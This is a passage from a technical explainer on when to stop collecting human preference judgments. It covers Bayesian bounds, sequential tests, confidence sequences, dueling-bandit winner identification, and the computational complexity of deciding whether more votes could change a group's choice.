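A published set of judgments about seven drinks illustrates the bound, with the tolerance set to zero. After six initial judgments, water ranks first, with twice the priority of either coffee or soda, and the bound is 0.353. The answer that water rates three times as high as tea lowers the bound to 0.143, and the same answer for beer lowers it to 0.049, so the questions end after 8 of the 21 possible judgments.

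That early stop depends heavily on the prior scale, σ₀, a guess set to 0.3 in this example. Six judgments that only just link seven options can't contradict one another, so they give no evidence about how noisy the person is, and the estimate s comes entirely from σ₀. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend a more cautious 0.6 in practice. With 0.6, the same formula gives a bound of 0.93 after six judgments and 0.27 after eight, so the collector would have to keep asking.

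They tested the recommended version on simulated people, with 11 or 15 options, three noise levels and 1,000 runs of each combination. It used 11% to 36% fewer questions than the limit, which was 2n questions after the initial comparisons. The reduction was largest with 11 options and the least noise, and smallest with 15 options and the most noise. Between 28% and 70% of runs stopped early because the bound fell below 10%, and the rest reached the limit. Among the runs that stopped early, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases. That is just under the nominal 10%, but the confidence interval for that figure extends to 13.5%.

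A fixed number of questions worked almost as well as the stopping rule. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek asked every simulated person a set number of questions, at least as many as the rule used on average, the rule found the best option significantly more often in only one of the six settings. The rule's main advantage is that the collector learns which cases have met the standard and which have run out of questions.

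All these answers came from a formula with the same kind of noise that the bound assumes. Real people get tired, and their answers can depend on the order of the questions. The savings may also be smaller for ordinary pairwise queries, because "A is better" gives less information than "A is three times better".

### Why early stopping does not distort a posterior

Checking a conventional significance test after every answer raises its error rate unless the test is corrected for repeated checks. A Bayesian posterior needs no such correction.

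Suppose an overseer compares two chatbots on ten prompts and prefers the first one's reply on eight. Let θ be the chance that she prefers the first chatbot on any one prompt. If the collector planned to ask ten questions, the probability of this result is 45 θ⁸(1−θ)². If the collector instead planned to stop when the other chatbot won a second time, and that happened on the tenth question, the probability is 9 θ⁸(1−θ)². The two probabilities differ only in the constant, which counts the possible orders of the answers. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability, so the constant cancels and the posterior for θ is the same under both plans.

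The same thing happens under any rule that uses only the recorded answers. Given those answers, the probability of stopping or asking another question does not depend on θ, so the decision adds no evidence about θ. This is also why adaptive questioning does not invalidate ALEC's bound. But if the collector stopped because the overseer looked unhappy with both replies, the decision would add evidence about θ, since her expression is not in the record.

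The argument establishes that the posterior follows correctly from the prior, the noise model and the data. If the prior or the noise model is wrong, the posterior can be badly wrong, and a stopping rule may end the questions before there is enough data to correct the error. Suppose a collector thinks A and B are equally likely to be an overseer's favourite and assumes that each independent answer is correct 90% of the time. She stops when one option is at least 95% likely to be the favourite. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 9, so she stops as soon as one option is two answers ahead, at odds of 81 to 1, and reports a 1.2% risk of error.

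If answers really are 90% reliable, she will be wrong 1.2% of the time, even though she checked after every answer. If they are 80% reliable, which roughly fits the people who repeated 68% of their choices after three days, she will be wrong 5.9% of the time, and at 70% she will be wrong 15.5% of the time. In all three cases, she does the same calculation on the answers she gets and reports the same risk.

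ALEC's simulations show the same weakness. With the less cautious prior scale of 0.3 and the highest noise level, losses were excessive in 17.1% to 17.7% of the runs that the bound stopped, compared with the nominal 10%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a related warning about testing language models rather than questioning people. Its method stops repeating test items when the interval for a model's score is narrow enough. In a simulation of right-or-wrong scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples rather than a defect in the model, and stresses that the method guarantees a narrow interval but doesn't guarantee that it will contain the true value at the stated rate.

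When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the software also multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. This forces more testing in case a rare success has not yet appeared. A collector who is 99% sure that an overseer is typical has a similar reason to ask a few more questions than the usual threshold requires.

### How long real people kept answering

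In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive procedure with a stopping rule on real people. Participants from academic communities compared pairs of outcomes for the US heart transplant system. Each outcome listed six figures, including the average years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance hearts travel. Participants could choose either outcome or say the two were too close to call.

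The researchers assumed that each participant's utility is a weighted sum of the six figures. Every answer rules out some sets of weights. The questions stop when the estimated weights are guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the true ones, measured as the distance between the two weight vectors, each of length 1. The guarantee holds if the answers contain no errors.

The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74), then ten more that tested the result. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded people who gave up, so that average describes only those willing to continue. The people who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, about a fifth of the way to 39.8, so it makes sense to ask the questions that matter most to the decision first.

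Quitting can also bias a result. Someone who leaves because she finds it distressing to weigh years of life against fairness has revealed something about her preferences that her eight answers may not show. If people like her are more likely to quit, averaging the weights of those who finished will misrepresent the group.

The fitted utilities predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% without the 12 that were "too close to call". The rate rises to 91.2% if predictions count as correct when the fitted utility misses the person's answer by no more than 0.1. With error-free answers and a truly linear utility, this rate should have been 100%, because weights within 0.05 of the true ones can reverse a preference only where the fitted gap is smaller than about 0.07. So roughly one answer in eleven conflicts with the assumptions behind the stopping guarantee. Some of these answers may be slips,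 and others may reflect preferences that no weighted sum can capture. Repeating questions would have helped to distinguish the two, but the researchers didn't ask anyone the same question twice.

In simulations, noise weakened the guarantee. When Zilberstein and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.1 to simulated people's comparisons, they could say only that the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, seven times the intended tolerance. With real answers, more flexible predictors did no better than the linear utility. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, the linear utility predicted 82.3% of test answers, and the best of several methods based on language models predicted 79.2%.

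The study also gives a rough idea of how much the answers improved the allocation decision. The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. In a simulation with data from 2019, this policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, without any questions about preferences. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, 0.37, so most of the benefit in this decision came from prioritising them.

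Nobody could have known beforehand that the simple policy would do so well by these people's standards. Zilberstein and colleagues also want accurate weights because they remain usable when the available policies change, whereas a guarantee that one policy is nearly the best of the current set applies only to that set. Someone who only needs to choose among the current policies could stop much sooner, perhaps before the point at which some people quit.

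## When answers are noisy, how much evidence is enough to stop?

The Bayesian rules of the previous section are only as reliable as their prior and noise model. A collector who doesn't trust hers can instead require that the procedure name a false winner at most 5% of the time, whatever people really prefer. An ordinary significance test guarantees this only if she fixes the number of answers beforehand and tests once. Sequential tests and confidence sequences guarantee it even if she checks after every answer. The number of answers they need depends mostly on how evenly people are split, and for close splits it is often more than anyone collects.

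### Why checking after every answer produces false winners

Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, and each answer comes from a new person chosen at random. A standard two-sided 5% test declares a winner if an even split would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed no more than 5% of the time. Six votes out of six meet that standard, as do eight out of nine and ten out of twelve.

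A collector who tests for significance once, after twelve answers, declares a false winner 3.9% of the time. If she tests after every answer and stops at the first significant result, she declares a false winner 3.1% of the time at the sixth answer, another 2.3% at the ninth and another 1.6% at the twelfth, about 7% in total. This total keeps rising as she collects more answers, and reaches 100% if she never gives up, because the test requires a lead of about twice the square root of the number of answers, and a random lead eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that square root.

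In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured how repeated checking affects language model leaderboards. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 test questions and checked the ranking at 200 evenly spaced points. A standard ranking method with a nominal 5% error rate, already corrected for the number of pairs, produced at least one false statement in 30% of runs with an exact test and in 51% with a normal approximation. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated looks caused the increase. Exact ties are the worst case, and when the models' accuracies differed by steps of 0.004, the rates after 200 looks were 4.6% and 11.7%.

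### Stopping when one option is far enough ahead

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The collector chooses two hypotheses to tell apart, for example that 60% of people prefer A or that only 40% do. Only the lead matters, as in the earlier example of stopping at a two-answer lead. Each vote shifts the evidence by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a lead of n votes favours one hypothesis over the other by a factor of 1.5ⁿ.

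For a 5% error rate, she stops when this factor reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19. A lead of 7 votes gives 17.1 and a lead of 8 gives 25.6, so she stops at 8. The chance that the wrong option reaches that lead first is 1/(1 + 25.6), or 3.8%. If 60% really prefer A, the lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 votes per answer on average. The final lead is +8 in 96.2% of cases and −8 in the rest, which averages 7.4, so she needs 7.4/0.2 = 37 answers on average.

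| Splits to tell apart | Lead needed | Chance of error | Average number of answers | Answers needed with one planned look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 or 40–60 | 8 | 3.8% | 37 | about 65 |
| 55–45 or 45–55 | 15 | 4.7% | 136 | about 270 |
| 52.5–47.5 or 47.5–52.5 | 30 | 4.7% | 543 | about 1,080 |

Halving the margin by which an overseer favors one option roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Each answer carries about half as much evidence, so the required lead doubles, and the lead also grows half as fast. Better statistics can't remove this increase. *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies an inequality to a more general problem. Here, that inequality implies that no rule with a 5% error rate can tell a 60–40 preference from a 40–60 one in fewer than 33 answers on average.

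The guarantee covers only splits at least as lopsided as the 60–40 she chose. If 55% prefer A, the 8-vote rule selects B 17% of the time. If people are evenly split, the rule takes 64 answers on average and still always selects a winner. By choosing 60–40, she has decided that mistakes about closer splits don't matter.

### Intervals that hold at every look

A confidence sequence, which doesn't require a margin, is a series of intervals, one after each answer. The probability that all of them contain the true share is at least 95%, so the collector can stop whenever she likes and the current interval is still valid.

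Suppose that exactly half of people prefer A, and a gambler who starts with 1 unit of capital bets on each answer at even odds. However she varies her stakes, her capital can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it does, the person collecting answers can reject the 50% hypothesis, no matter how often they have checked the results. Statisticians call such a record of capital an e-process. It must never go below zero, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value must be at most 1 under any stopping rule.

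The collector can run the same kind of bet against every possible share θ, with the odds set to be fair if θ is true, and keep the values against which the gambler has less than 20. One simple scheme spreads its bets evenly over all possible shares. After n answers with k votes for A,

capital against θ = 1 / ((n + 1) × probability of exactly k votes out of n if the share is θ)

Suppose 60 of the first 100 people prefer A. An even split would produce exactly 60 votes for A with probability 1.08%, so the capital against θ = 0.5 is 1/(101 × 0.0108) = 0.91, and the gambler has lost money. This scheme's interval runs from 44% to 75%, compared with 50.4% to 69.6% for the ordinary 95% interval. If A keeps getting 60% of the votes, the scheme excludes an even split after about 280 answers in total.

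Wald's test takes only 37 because it assumes that the split is at least 60–40 one way or the other. The confidence sequence doesn't assume this, so it also has to avoid declaring a winner when there is none.

### How close are real comparisons?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimated how many votes it takes to compare two AI models with a single planned test. Let the margin m be the distance between the share of people who prefer one model and 50%. For a 5% test with a 90% chance of detecting the difference,

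number of votes ≈ 2.63 / m²

This gives 263 votes for a 60–40 split and 1,051 for a 55–45 split. These are best-case figures, because Lee discards ties and assumes that votes are independent.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from two models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 percentage points, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. Six of the pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 7.2 points would take 506 votes to detect. Margins were also within 10 points in 14.2% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% in a dataset of generated code.

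Lee argues that curated benchmarks make differences easier to detect because they use a fixed set of structured tasks. On matched pairs of models, preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on one such benchmark, MT-Bench, than in Chatbot Arena, with a median variance ratio of about 1.5. But the reported margins don't support the further claim that MT-Bench widens them. Its median margin is 28.5 points, smaller than Arena's, and three of its 15 pairs are near-ties that would need 1,878 votes. Because the two sets of margins cover different model pairs, this comparison neither refutes the argument nor shows that curation saves votes.

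Adjusting how votes are divided among prompts doesn't always help. Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no allocation does substantially better in the worst case than sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency. A preliminary round to find the informative prompts can help when the difference is concentrated in a few kinds.

To use the formula, the collector must know the margin before she has measured it. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and gives the example of a 56% result from 50 votes, which implies a budget of 731. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. A true share of 70% would need only 66 votes, and if the true split is even, no number of votes can establish a winner. With a confidence sequence, she doesn't have to guess the margin, because collection runs longer when the split is close. She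 may still need a maximum budget, and if she reaches it, she should report the result as undecided, not as evidence that the two models are equally good.

### From two options to many

With more than two options, the collector also has to choose which pair to ask about. Theorists call this the dueling-bandit problem. For each pair of options i and j, a random answer favours i with a fixed but unknown probability, and the gap Δ_ij is that probability minus one half. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the basic version doesn't assume that options have scores, so a majority of answers can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

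The simplest method is elimination. The collector keeps a confidence sequence for every pair, drops an option when an interval shows that it loses to another, and stops when one is left. Each pair is another chance to make an error, so she must divide the 5% among them. With 10 options there are 90 statements of the form "i beats j", and the gambler's capital must reach 90/0.05 = 1,800 instead of 20 before the collector accepts any of them. Capital grows exponentially when a bet is good, so reaching 1,800 takes only about 2.5 times as many answers per pair as reaching 20.

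Generalized likelihood-ratio stopping, also called Chernoff stopping, looks at the leader's closest rival instead. It was designed for ordinary bandits, in which each answer rates one option. For a leader a and a rival b, the collector computes

Z = log (highest likelihood of the data if a is at least as good as b / highest likelihood if b is at least as good as a)

She stops when Z is above a threshold for every rival. The threshold has to account for the fact that she checks repeatedly and that the leader can change, and its validity has to be proved separately for each kind of model. For yes-or-no ratings of K options, the threshold log(2t(K−1)/δ) works, where t is the number of answers so far and δ is the permitted error rate.

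Park, Hwang and Park (2026), in *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification*, replace these thresholds with a stopping rule based on bets. They set up an e-process against every possible state of the world in which the current leader is not the best option, and stop when all of the e-processes are large enough. The threshold is 1/δ if shared features link the options, and (K−1)/δ if nothing does. It doesn't rise with t, but the e-processes are smaller than the highest likelihood would suggest, because each bet has to be placed before seeing the answer. Their framework includes two existing likelihood-ratio rules as special cases.

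For logistic models, Park and colleagues' gambler predicts each answer from estimates based on the earlier ones. Her capital is then multiplied by the probability she gave the observed answer, divided by that answer's probability under the hypothesis she is betting against. Park and colleagues don't cover pairwise queries, but the same bet would be valid for them under the Bradley–Terry model, since it requires only a probability for each answer to the chosen question.

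They prove that, as the permitted error rate approaches zero, their full algorithm needs as few answers as possible. At practical error rates, it can be far from optimal. In a simulation with 10 options and a 10% error rate, it used 3,550 answers on average, compared with the lower bound of 244 in Wu and colleagues for the same problem.

### What it costs to identify a Condorcet winner

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) works out how the number of comparisons depends on the gaps, assuming that a Condorcet winner exists.

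The direct way to identify it is to show that it beats every rival. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes

direct cost = log(1/δ) × the sum, over all rivals i, of 1 / (winner's gap over i)²

Each term reflects the number of questions needed to establish that the winner beats one rival, and log(1/δ) reflects the confidence required. If one rival is nearly tied with the winner, its term can dominate the sum.

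The indirect way is to show that every other option loses to somebody. Suppose s_i opponents beat option i by a gap of at least g_i. The cost then has two parts:

certification cost = log(1/δ) × the sum of 1/g_i²

search cost = the sum of K/(s_i g_i²) + log(1/δ) × the largest K/(s_i g_i²)

Certification means confirming one defeat for each losing option. Big defeats take fewer answers to confirm, so the collector looks for an opponent that beats the option by a wide margin. If 10 out of 100 opponents do, the collector has to try about 10 before finding one, and each trial takes about 1/g_i² answers, where g_i is that margin. Requiring higher confidence increases the number of answers spent searching only for the option whose defeats are hardest to find.

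If there are 101 options and the error rate is 5%, the savings can be large. Suppose the winner beats each of the others with 52% of the votes, but each losing option also loses 75–25 to ten other losing options. Comparing the winner directly with every other option takes about 749,000 comparisons. Using the lopsided losses instead takes 16,600 comparisons to find them and 4,800 to certify the winner, which reduces the total by a factor of 35. These figures show how the number of comparisons scales, but they can't be used to plan how many to collect, because the full bound also has an unspecified constant and logarithmic factors, one of them raised to the sixth power.

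Saad and colleagues' algorithm automatically gets the smaller of the two totals, up to those factors. In each round, it searches all the options, including those already dropped, for a strong opponent to each remaining option. It also estimates how each remaining option does against the rest of the remaining field, combines the two results into a score and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If the run ends without enough evidence to certify a winner, the collector doubles the budget and starts again.

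They also prove that no reliable method can avoid the extra search. For any such method, they can rearrange the gaps so that it needs about this many comparisons with probability at least δ, while keeping the winner and the gaps that determine this number the same. Karnin's (2016) earlier bound on the average number of comparisons is smaller when δ is tiny. Both bounds are correct because a few very long runs need not raise the average much. A collector who wants to be 95% sure of finishing within her budget must plan for the larger number.

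### If there is no Condorcet winner

Without a Condorcet winner, elimination can name an option that shouldn't win. In a large population split like the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues, the majorities form a cycle: A beats B (52%), B beats C (57%) and C beats A (65%). C's win over A is the clearest result, so the collector will usually drop A first. She then finds that B beats C and drops C, which leaves B, although most people prefer A to B.

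The indirect method has the same weakness, because showing that all the other options lose identifies the winner only if some option never loses. A cautious collector would compare the last option directly with all the others, including those she dropped, because this check doesn't assume that such an option exists.

Confidence sequences for the pairs can also test whether a Condorcet winner exists. The answer is yes once the intervals show that one option beats all the others, and no once they show that every option loses to at least one other. An exact tie can leave the question open forever. In the example, the collector must establish all three majorities to show that there is no Condorcet winner. By Lee's formula, separate planned tests would take about 110 votes for C against A, 620 for B against C and 5,600 for A against B, before correcting for testing three pairs.

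If no option beats every other, choosing a winner requires another voting rule. A Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others, always exists, but in a three-way cycle each option beats one other, so all three tie. The Borda rule uses the size of each majority as well as its direction. In the dueling-bandit setting, the Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of beating the others. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) estimates this average by comparing an option with randomly drawn opponents. This turns the problem into an ordinary bandit problem, in which each option has its own success rate.

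Changing the rule can change the winner even if a Condorcet winner exists. In part of an example from Chen and colleagues, one option beats each of two rivals with probability 55%, so its average win probability is 55%. The stronger rival always beats the weaker one, so its average is (45% + 100%)/2 = 72.5%, and it wins under Borda. The collector should therefore not switch to Borda just because the Condorcet winner is taking too long to find.

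### Rankings that stay valid as results arrive

Khosravi and Huo extend the betting approach from a single winner to a complete ranking. In their setting, every model answers the same questions and gets a score between 0 and 1 on each. For every pair of models j and l, one gambler bets that j will outscore l, and another bets that l will outscore j.

The method then tests every ordering of the models, with ties allowed. There are 13 orderings of three models and 545,835 of eight, so larger sets need a shortcut. If an ordering is true, some of the bets are fair or unfavourable, so their capital should stay low. When the average capital in those bets reaches 20, the method discards the ordering. Its output includes only the claims that hold in every remaining ordering. Averaging is valid however strongly the models' scores are correlated, because the expected value of an average is always the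 average of the expected values. In the simulation with six tied models and 200 looks, this method produced a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 language models on six public benchmarks, with the questions in 50 random orders. For the 20 highest-scoring models, the method had established half of the true pairwise differences by the halfway point of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 99% by the end. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it had established none by the halfway point and 82% by the end. The data clearly supported much less of the ranking than a leaderboard displays.

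Narrower questions needed much less data. The method used 6.2% of the full evaluation to establish whether each of the 395 models was in the top three on MMLU, because it could stop testing most models early. It used 31% for the top 20 alone, where the differences are smaller. Of 900 runs with sets of 8 or 20 models, one contained a false statement. Allowing unlimited looks had only a small disadvantage halfway through, when the method matched or beat the strongest fixed-sample alternative on five of the six benchmarks. At an early planned look, however, the fixed-sample methods established more.

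The method could apply to overseers who rank every option, though it doesn't cover pairwise votes. Each person would take the place of a test question, and each option's score would be its Borda points from that person divided by the maximum possible. If the collector invited people in random order, she could get a valid Borda ranking after every reply. However, ranking every option is much more work for each person than answering a few pairwise queries.

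### What the guarantees assume

None of these methods works without assumptions about where the answers come from. They differ in what the collector must fix in advance and in how the answers may depend on one another:

| Method | Fixed beforehand | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One significance test | The number of answers | None |
| Wald's test | The two splits to tell apart | None |
| Bet against "A is not preferred" | The error rate and betting rule | The chance of a vote for A may change with earlier answers, if it never exceeds 50% when A is not preferred |
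| Condorcet-winner search | The options, one of which must be a Condorcet winner | The choice of pair may depend on earlier answers, but the chance of each result may not |
| Rank confidence sequences | The models and a random order of questions | Any dependence between models' scores on the same question |

The win rate being estimated must also stay fixed. Online training changes the model, so early votes are about a different model from late ones, and an interval computed from all the votes doesn't describe the current model's win rate.

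The answers must represent the intended population, and early stopping makes this harder. Suppose a quarter of people reply quickly and 60% of them prefer A, while only 40% of the others do. Overall, 55% prefer B. If the first few dozen answers all come from quick repliers, a collector using the 8-vote rule will pick A 96% of the time. A large fixed sample would have included some of the slower people. The collector can avoid the problem by choosing people in random order and counting their answers in that order, even if she has to wait for some of them.

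Repeated answers from one person cause a similar error. If the population is evenly split but each person always gives the same answer, asking one person eight times gives her favourite an eight-vote lead. The collector can ask each person once, or combine each person's answers into a single score between 0 and 1 and bet on those scores.

Even weak correlation matters when the split is close. If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, Lee calculates that the equivalent of n₀ independent votes requires

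n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

For a 55–45 split, a correlation of 0.0001 between votes raises the number needed from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because even an unlimited number is worth only 1,000 independent ones (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation). Lee found almost no effect of correlation among votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena. But few prompts there occur more than once, so the check had little chance of detecting an effect, and it didn't examine correlation among votes by the same person.

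An influence that everyone shares, such as advice from the same AI system, can be impossible to detect from the votes. If it moves everyone's chance of choosing A from 45% to 55%, the answers look exactly like independent votes from a population that prefers A. More votes only narrow the interval around the wrong share.

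## When can no further answer change a group's choice?

Statistical stopping rules leave some risk of choosing the wrong winner because answers are noisy and come from a sample. If the group is fixed and every answer is correct and final, the collector can stop with certainty once the missing answers can't change the result. How soon that happens, and how hard it is to detect, depend on the voting rule. For some voting rules, no known method detects it quickly in every case.

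### Possible and necessary winners

*Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) gives the standard definitions of possible and necessary winners. A completion fills in all the missing answers consistently with the given ones, so that everyone has a full ranking. An option is a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them. There is always at least one possible winner, but there may be no necessary winner.

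Each answer removes completions. An overseer who has said nothing about responses A, B and C could have any of six rankings. If she prefers A to B, three remain, and if she also prefers A to C, two remain (A > B > C and A > C > B). Since no answer adds a completion, an option that can no longer win cannot become a possible winner again, and a necessary winner remains one whatever the overseers answer next. Konczak and Lang show that preference collection is over exactly when the possible and necessary winners are the same options.

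### Nine overseers and three responses

Nine overseers can answer 27 pairwise queries about three responses. Suppose five of them have each put A above B and A above C. These ten answers reduce the number of completions from 6⁹, about 10 million, to 2⁵ × 6⁴ = 41,472. In all of them, at least five of the nine overseers prefer A to B and at least five prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner whatever the other 17 answers are.

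The Borda winner is still undecided. A has 10 points from the five people who put it first. If all five rank B second, and the other four rank B first and A last, B wins with 13 points to A's 10 and C's 4.

| Rule | Worst case for A after ten answers | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Five of nine prefer A to each rival | Yes |
| Plurality | A has five first places, a rival has four | Yes |
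| Borda | A has 10 points, B has 13 | No |
| Veto (fewest last places wins) | A has four last places, B has none | No |

Suppose the collector keeps finding people who put A first. After six of them, or 12 answers, A is sure of 12 points, but B could also reach 12 with six second places and three first places. A now wins or ties in every completion, so it is a necessary winner under Konczak and Lang's definition. But B and C are still possible winners, so the collector can't stop unless she has a tie-breaking rule that favours A. The seventh person's first answer, that she prefers A to one of the others, rules out a tie, so the Borda winner is settled after 13 answers. A collector who checks only after each person's second answer will stop at 14.

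The two rules can still disagree after all 27 answers. If the last four people rank B first and A last, A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. The collector must therefore fix the voting rule before the stopping rule. Otherwise, she can look at the first ten answers and either stop and announce A or continue and perhaps announce B, which gives her unintended influence over the result. She must also fix the group, because five people are no longer a majority if a tenth overseer joins.

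### Two versions of the stopping problem

Nine people's blank ballots over ten options can be filled in about 10⁵⁹ ways, so a useful test has to avoid listing them all. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (Walsh, 2008) separates two versions of the problem of deciding whether only one option can still win. In the first, the collector asks for whole ballots, so each person has ranked either everything or nothing. In the second, she asks for single comparisons, so some ballots may be partly filled in. Pairwise questions lead to the second version, which is at least as hard because it includes every case of the first.

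Walsh's test for a Condorcet winner is fast for both. It has three possible outcomes:

- If more than half of the people have put one option above each of its rivals, that option is the Condorcet winner.
- If every option has some rival that more than half of the people have put above it, there can't be a Condorcet winner.
- Otherwise, the missing answers still matter.

The collector can stop in either of the first two cases, but in the second she needs another rule to choose a winner. The test runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people and options. With 100 people and 50 options, it takes about 245,000 simple checks, which is trivial for a computer.

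The Borda test is also fast, but it is easy to get wrong. Konczak and Lang compared the leader's lowest possible score with each rival's highest possible score, and *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) points out a subtle mistake in their proofs. Suppose all nine overseers have put A above B and said nothing about C. A must finish at least nine points ahead of B, because every overseer gives it at least one point more. The comparison misses this and leaves a tie open, because A's lowest possible score and B's highest are both 9. A scores 9 only if everyone ranks it second, behind C, and B scores 9 only if everyone ranks it second, behind A, so the two scores can't occur together.

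For each rival to A, Xia and Conitzer's corrected test finds the largest lead over A that each person's ballot could still give that rival. If a person hasn't put A above the rival, the test places the rival as high and A as low as her answers allow. If she has, it places the two as close together as her answers allow. A is certain to win if these leads add up to less than zero for every rival. In the example with ten answers, the five people who put A first contribute −1 each to B's lead and the other four contribute +2 each, for a total of +3, the gap between 13 and 10.

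Finding out which options can still win is harder. Xia and Conitzer prove that this is NP-complete for Borda, even if each ballot has at most four undecided pairs, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The stopping test compares the leader with one rival at a time, but an option can win only if a single way of completing the ballots puts it ahead of all its rivals. A collector may therefore be able to tell that she must continue but not be able to list all the options that can still win, and that list would have helped her decide what to ask.

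This difficulty remains even when nearly all the answers are known. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, prove that one or two undecided pairs per ballot are enough to make the problem NP-complete for several common voting rules, including Copeland and maximin, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best.

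The fast Borda test also depends on wanting a single winner, but a developer might want a shortlist of the best k responses. According to *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (2020), if k can vary, checking whether an option is certain to be on the shortlist is computationally hard for a broad class of rules that give points by rank.

### Why half-finished ballots can be harder than blank ones

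For several other rules, the test is computationally hard (coNP-complete) in one or both versions. Two completions with different winners are enough to show that collection is not over, and a computer can check them quickly. No known method always gives a short proof that collection is over. If a search fails to find a second possible winner, there may not be one, or the search may have missed it.

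| Rule | Whole ballots | Single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, plurality, Borda, veto | Fast | Fast |
| Copeland | Fast | Hard with many options |
| Knockout | Fast | Hard with many options, or with four options and weighted votes |
| Instant runoff | Hard with many options, or with three options and weighted votes | Hard in the same cases |

If the number of options is fixed and all votes count equally, every test in the table runs in polynomial time. There are about 10 million ways to fill in nine blank ballots ranking three options, but for most voting rules only 2,002 cases need checking, because the result depends only on how many people give each of the six rankings.

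In knockout voting, options meet in pairs according to a fixed bracket, and the majority's choice advances. A small example can illustrate Walsh's proof that the single-comparison test is hard. Suppose A meets B, the winner meets C, and the winner of that contest meets D. Votes have different weights, perhaps because the overseers represent different numbers of users. The total weight is 23, so an option needs 12 to win a contest.

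| Weight | Ranking so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, D, B, A |
| 5 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 2 | D, B, A, C |
| 4 | A above C, nothing else known |
| 6 | A above C, nothing else known |

D is already certain to beat A and B, with a weight of 13 in each case, and A is certain to beat C by 12 to 11. D therefore wins unless B knocks out A, C knocks out B, and C then beats D.

B has 8 against A and needs at least 4 more, and C has 6 against B and needs at least 6 more. No unfinished ballot can add to both totals, because a person who puts B above A and A above C must also put B above C. The remaining weight of 10 therefore has to split into exactly 4 and 6. The two unfinished ballots have those weights, and both people can also put C above D, so C can still win and the collector has to keep asking. If the weights were 5 and 5, D would be certain to win.

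With many unfinished ballots, the collector must work out whether some subset of the weights adds up to exactly the right number. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. With four options and small whole-number weights, a computer can tabulate the reachable totals instead of trying every subset, so the problem is slow only when the weights are large. Xia and Conitzer show that knockout voting is also hard with equally weighted votes if the number of options can grow. With three options it is easy even when the weights differ, and Walsh's method needs to check only four completions.

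Blank ballots avoid the conflict between B's needs and C's. To find out whether an option can win, a computer works up the bracket, checking at each contest whether an option from one half could beat some possible winner of the other half if everyone with a blank ballot preferred it. These people can rank all of the first half above all of the second, then order each half as its own contests require, so no two contests require contradictory rankings. This agrees with an earlier finding. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) studied whether a group of weighted voters could make a chosen option win, and knockout was the only rule it examined for which the problem was not hard.

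Walsh concludes that a collector might prefer to ask for whole ballots because she can then easily tell when to stop. This saves computation, but ranking ten responses takes an overseer much longer than answering one pairwise query. Computing time is usually much cheaper than an overseer's time, so saving it seems a poor reason to abandon pairwise queries.

Under instant runoff, which voting theorists call single transferable vote, deciding when to stop is hard even with whole ballots. In a case adapted from another of Walsh's proofs, overseers with a total weight of 17 rank B, C, A, others with a total weight of 12 rank A, B, C, and others with a total weight of 12 rank C, B, A. Three blank ballots have weights of 2, 4 and 6. If a weight of 6 goes to A and 6 to C, B is eliminated with 17 first-place votes against 18 for each of the others. Its votes transfer to C, which wins 35 to 18. If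 the blank ballots had weights of 4 and 8, they could not be split evenly and B would be certain to win. The collector therefore again faces a partition problem, which is to decide whether the blank ballots can be split into two groups of equal weight. In both cases B is already the Condorcet winner, with at least 29 of the total weight of 53 against each rival, so a collector looking for a Condorcet winner could stop.

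### The disagreement over Copeland

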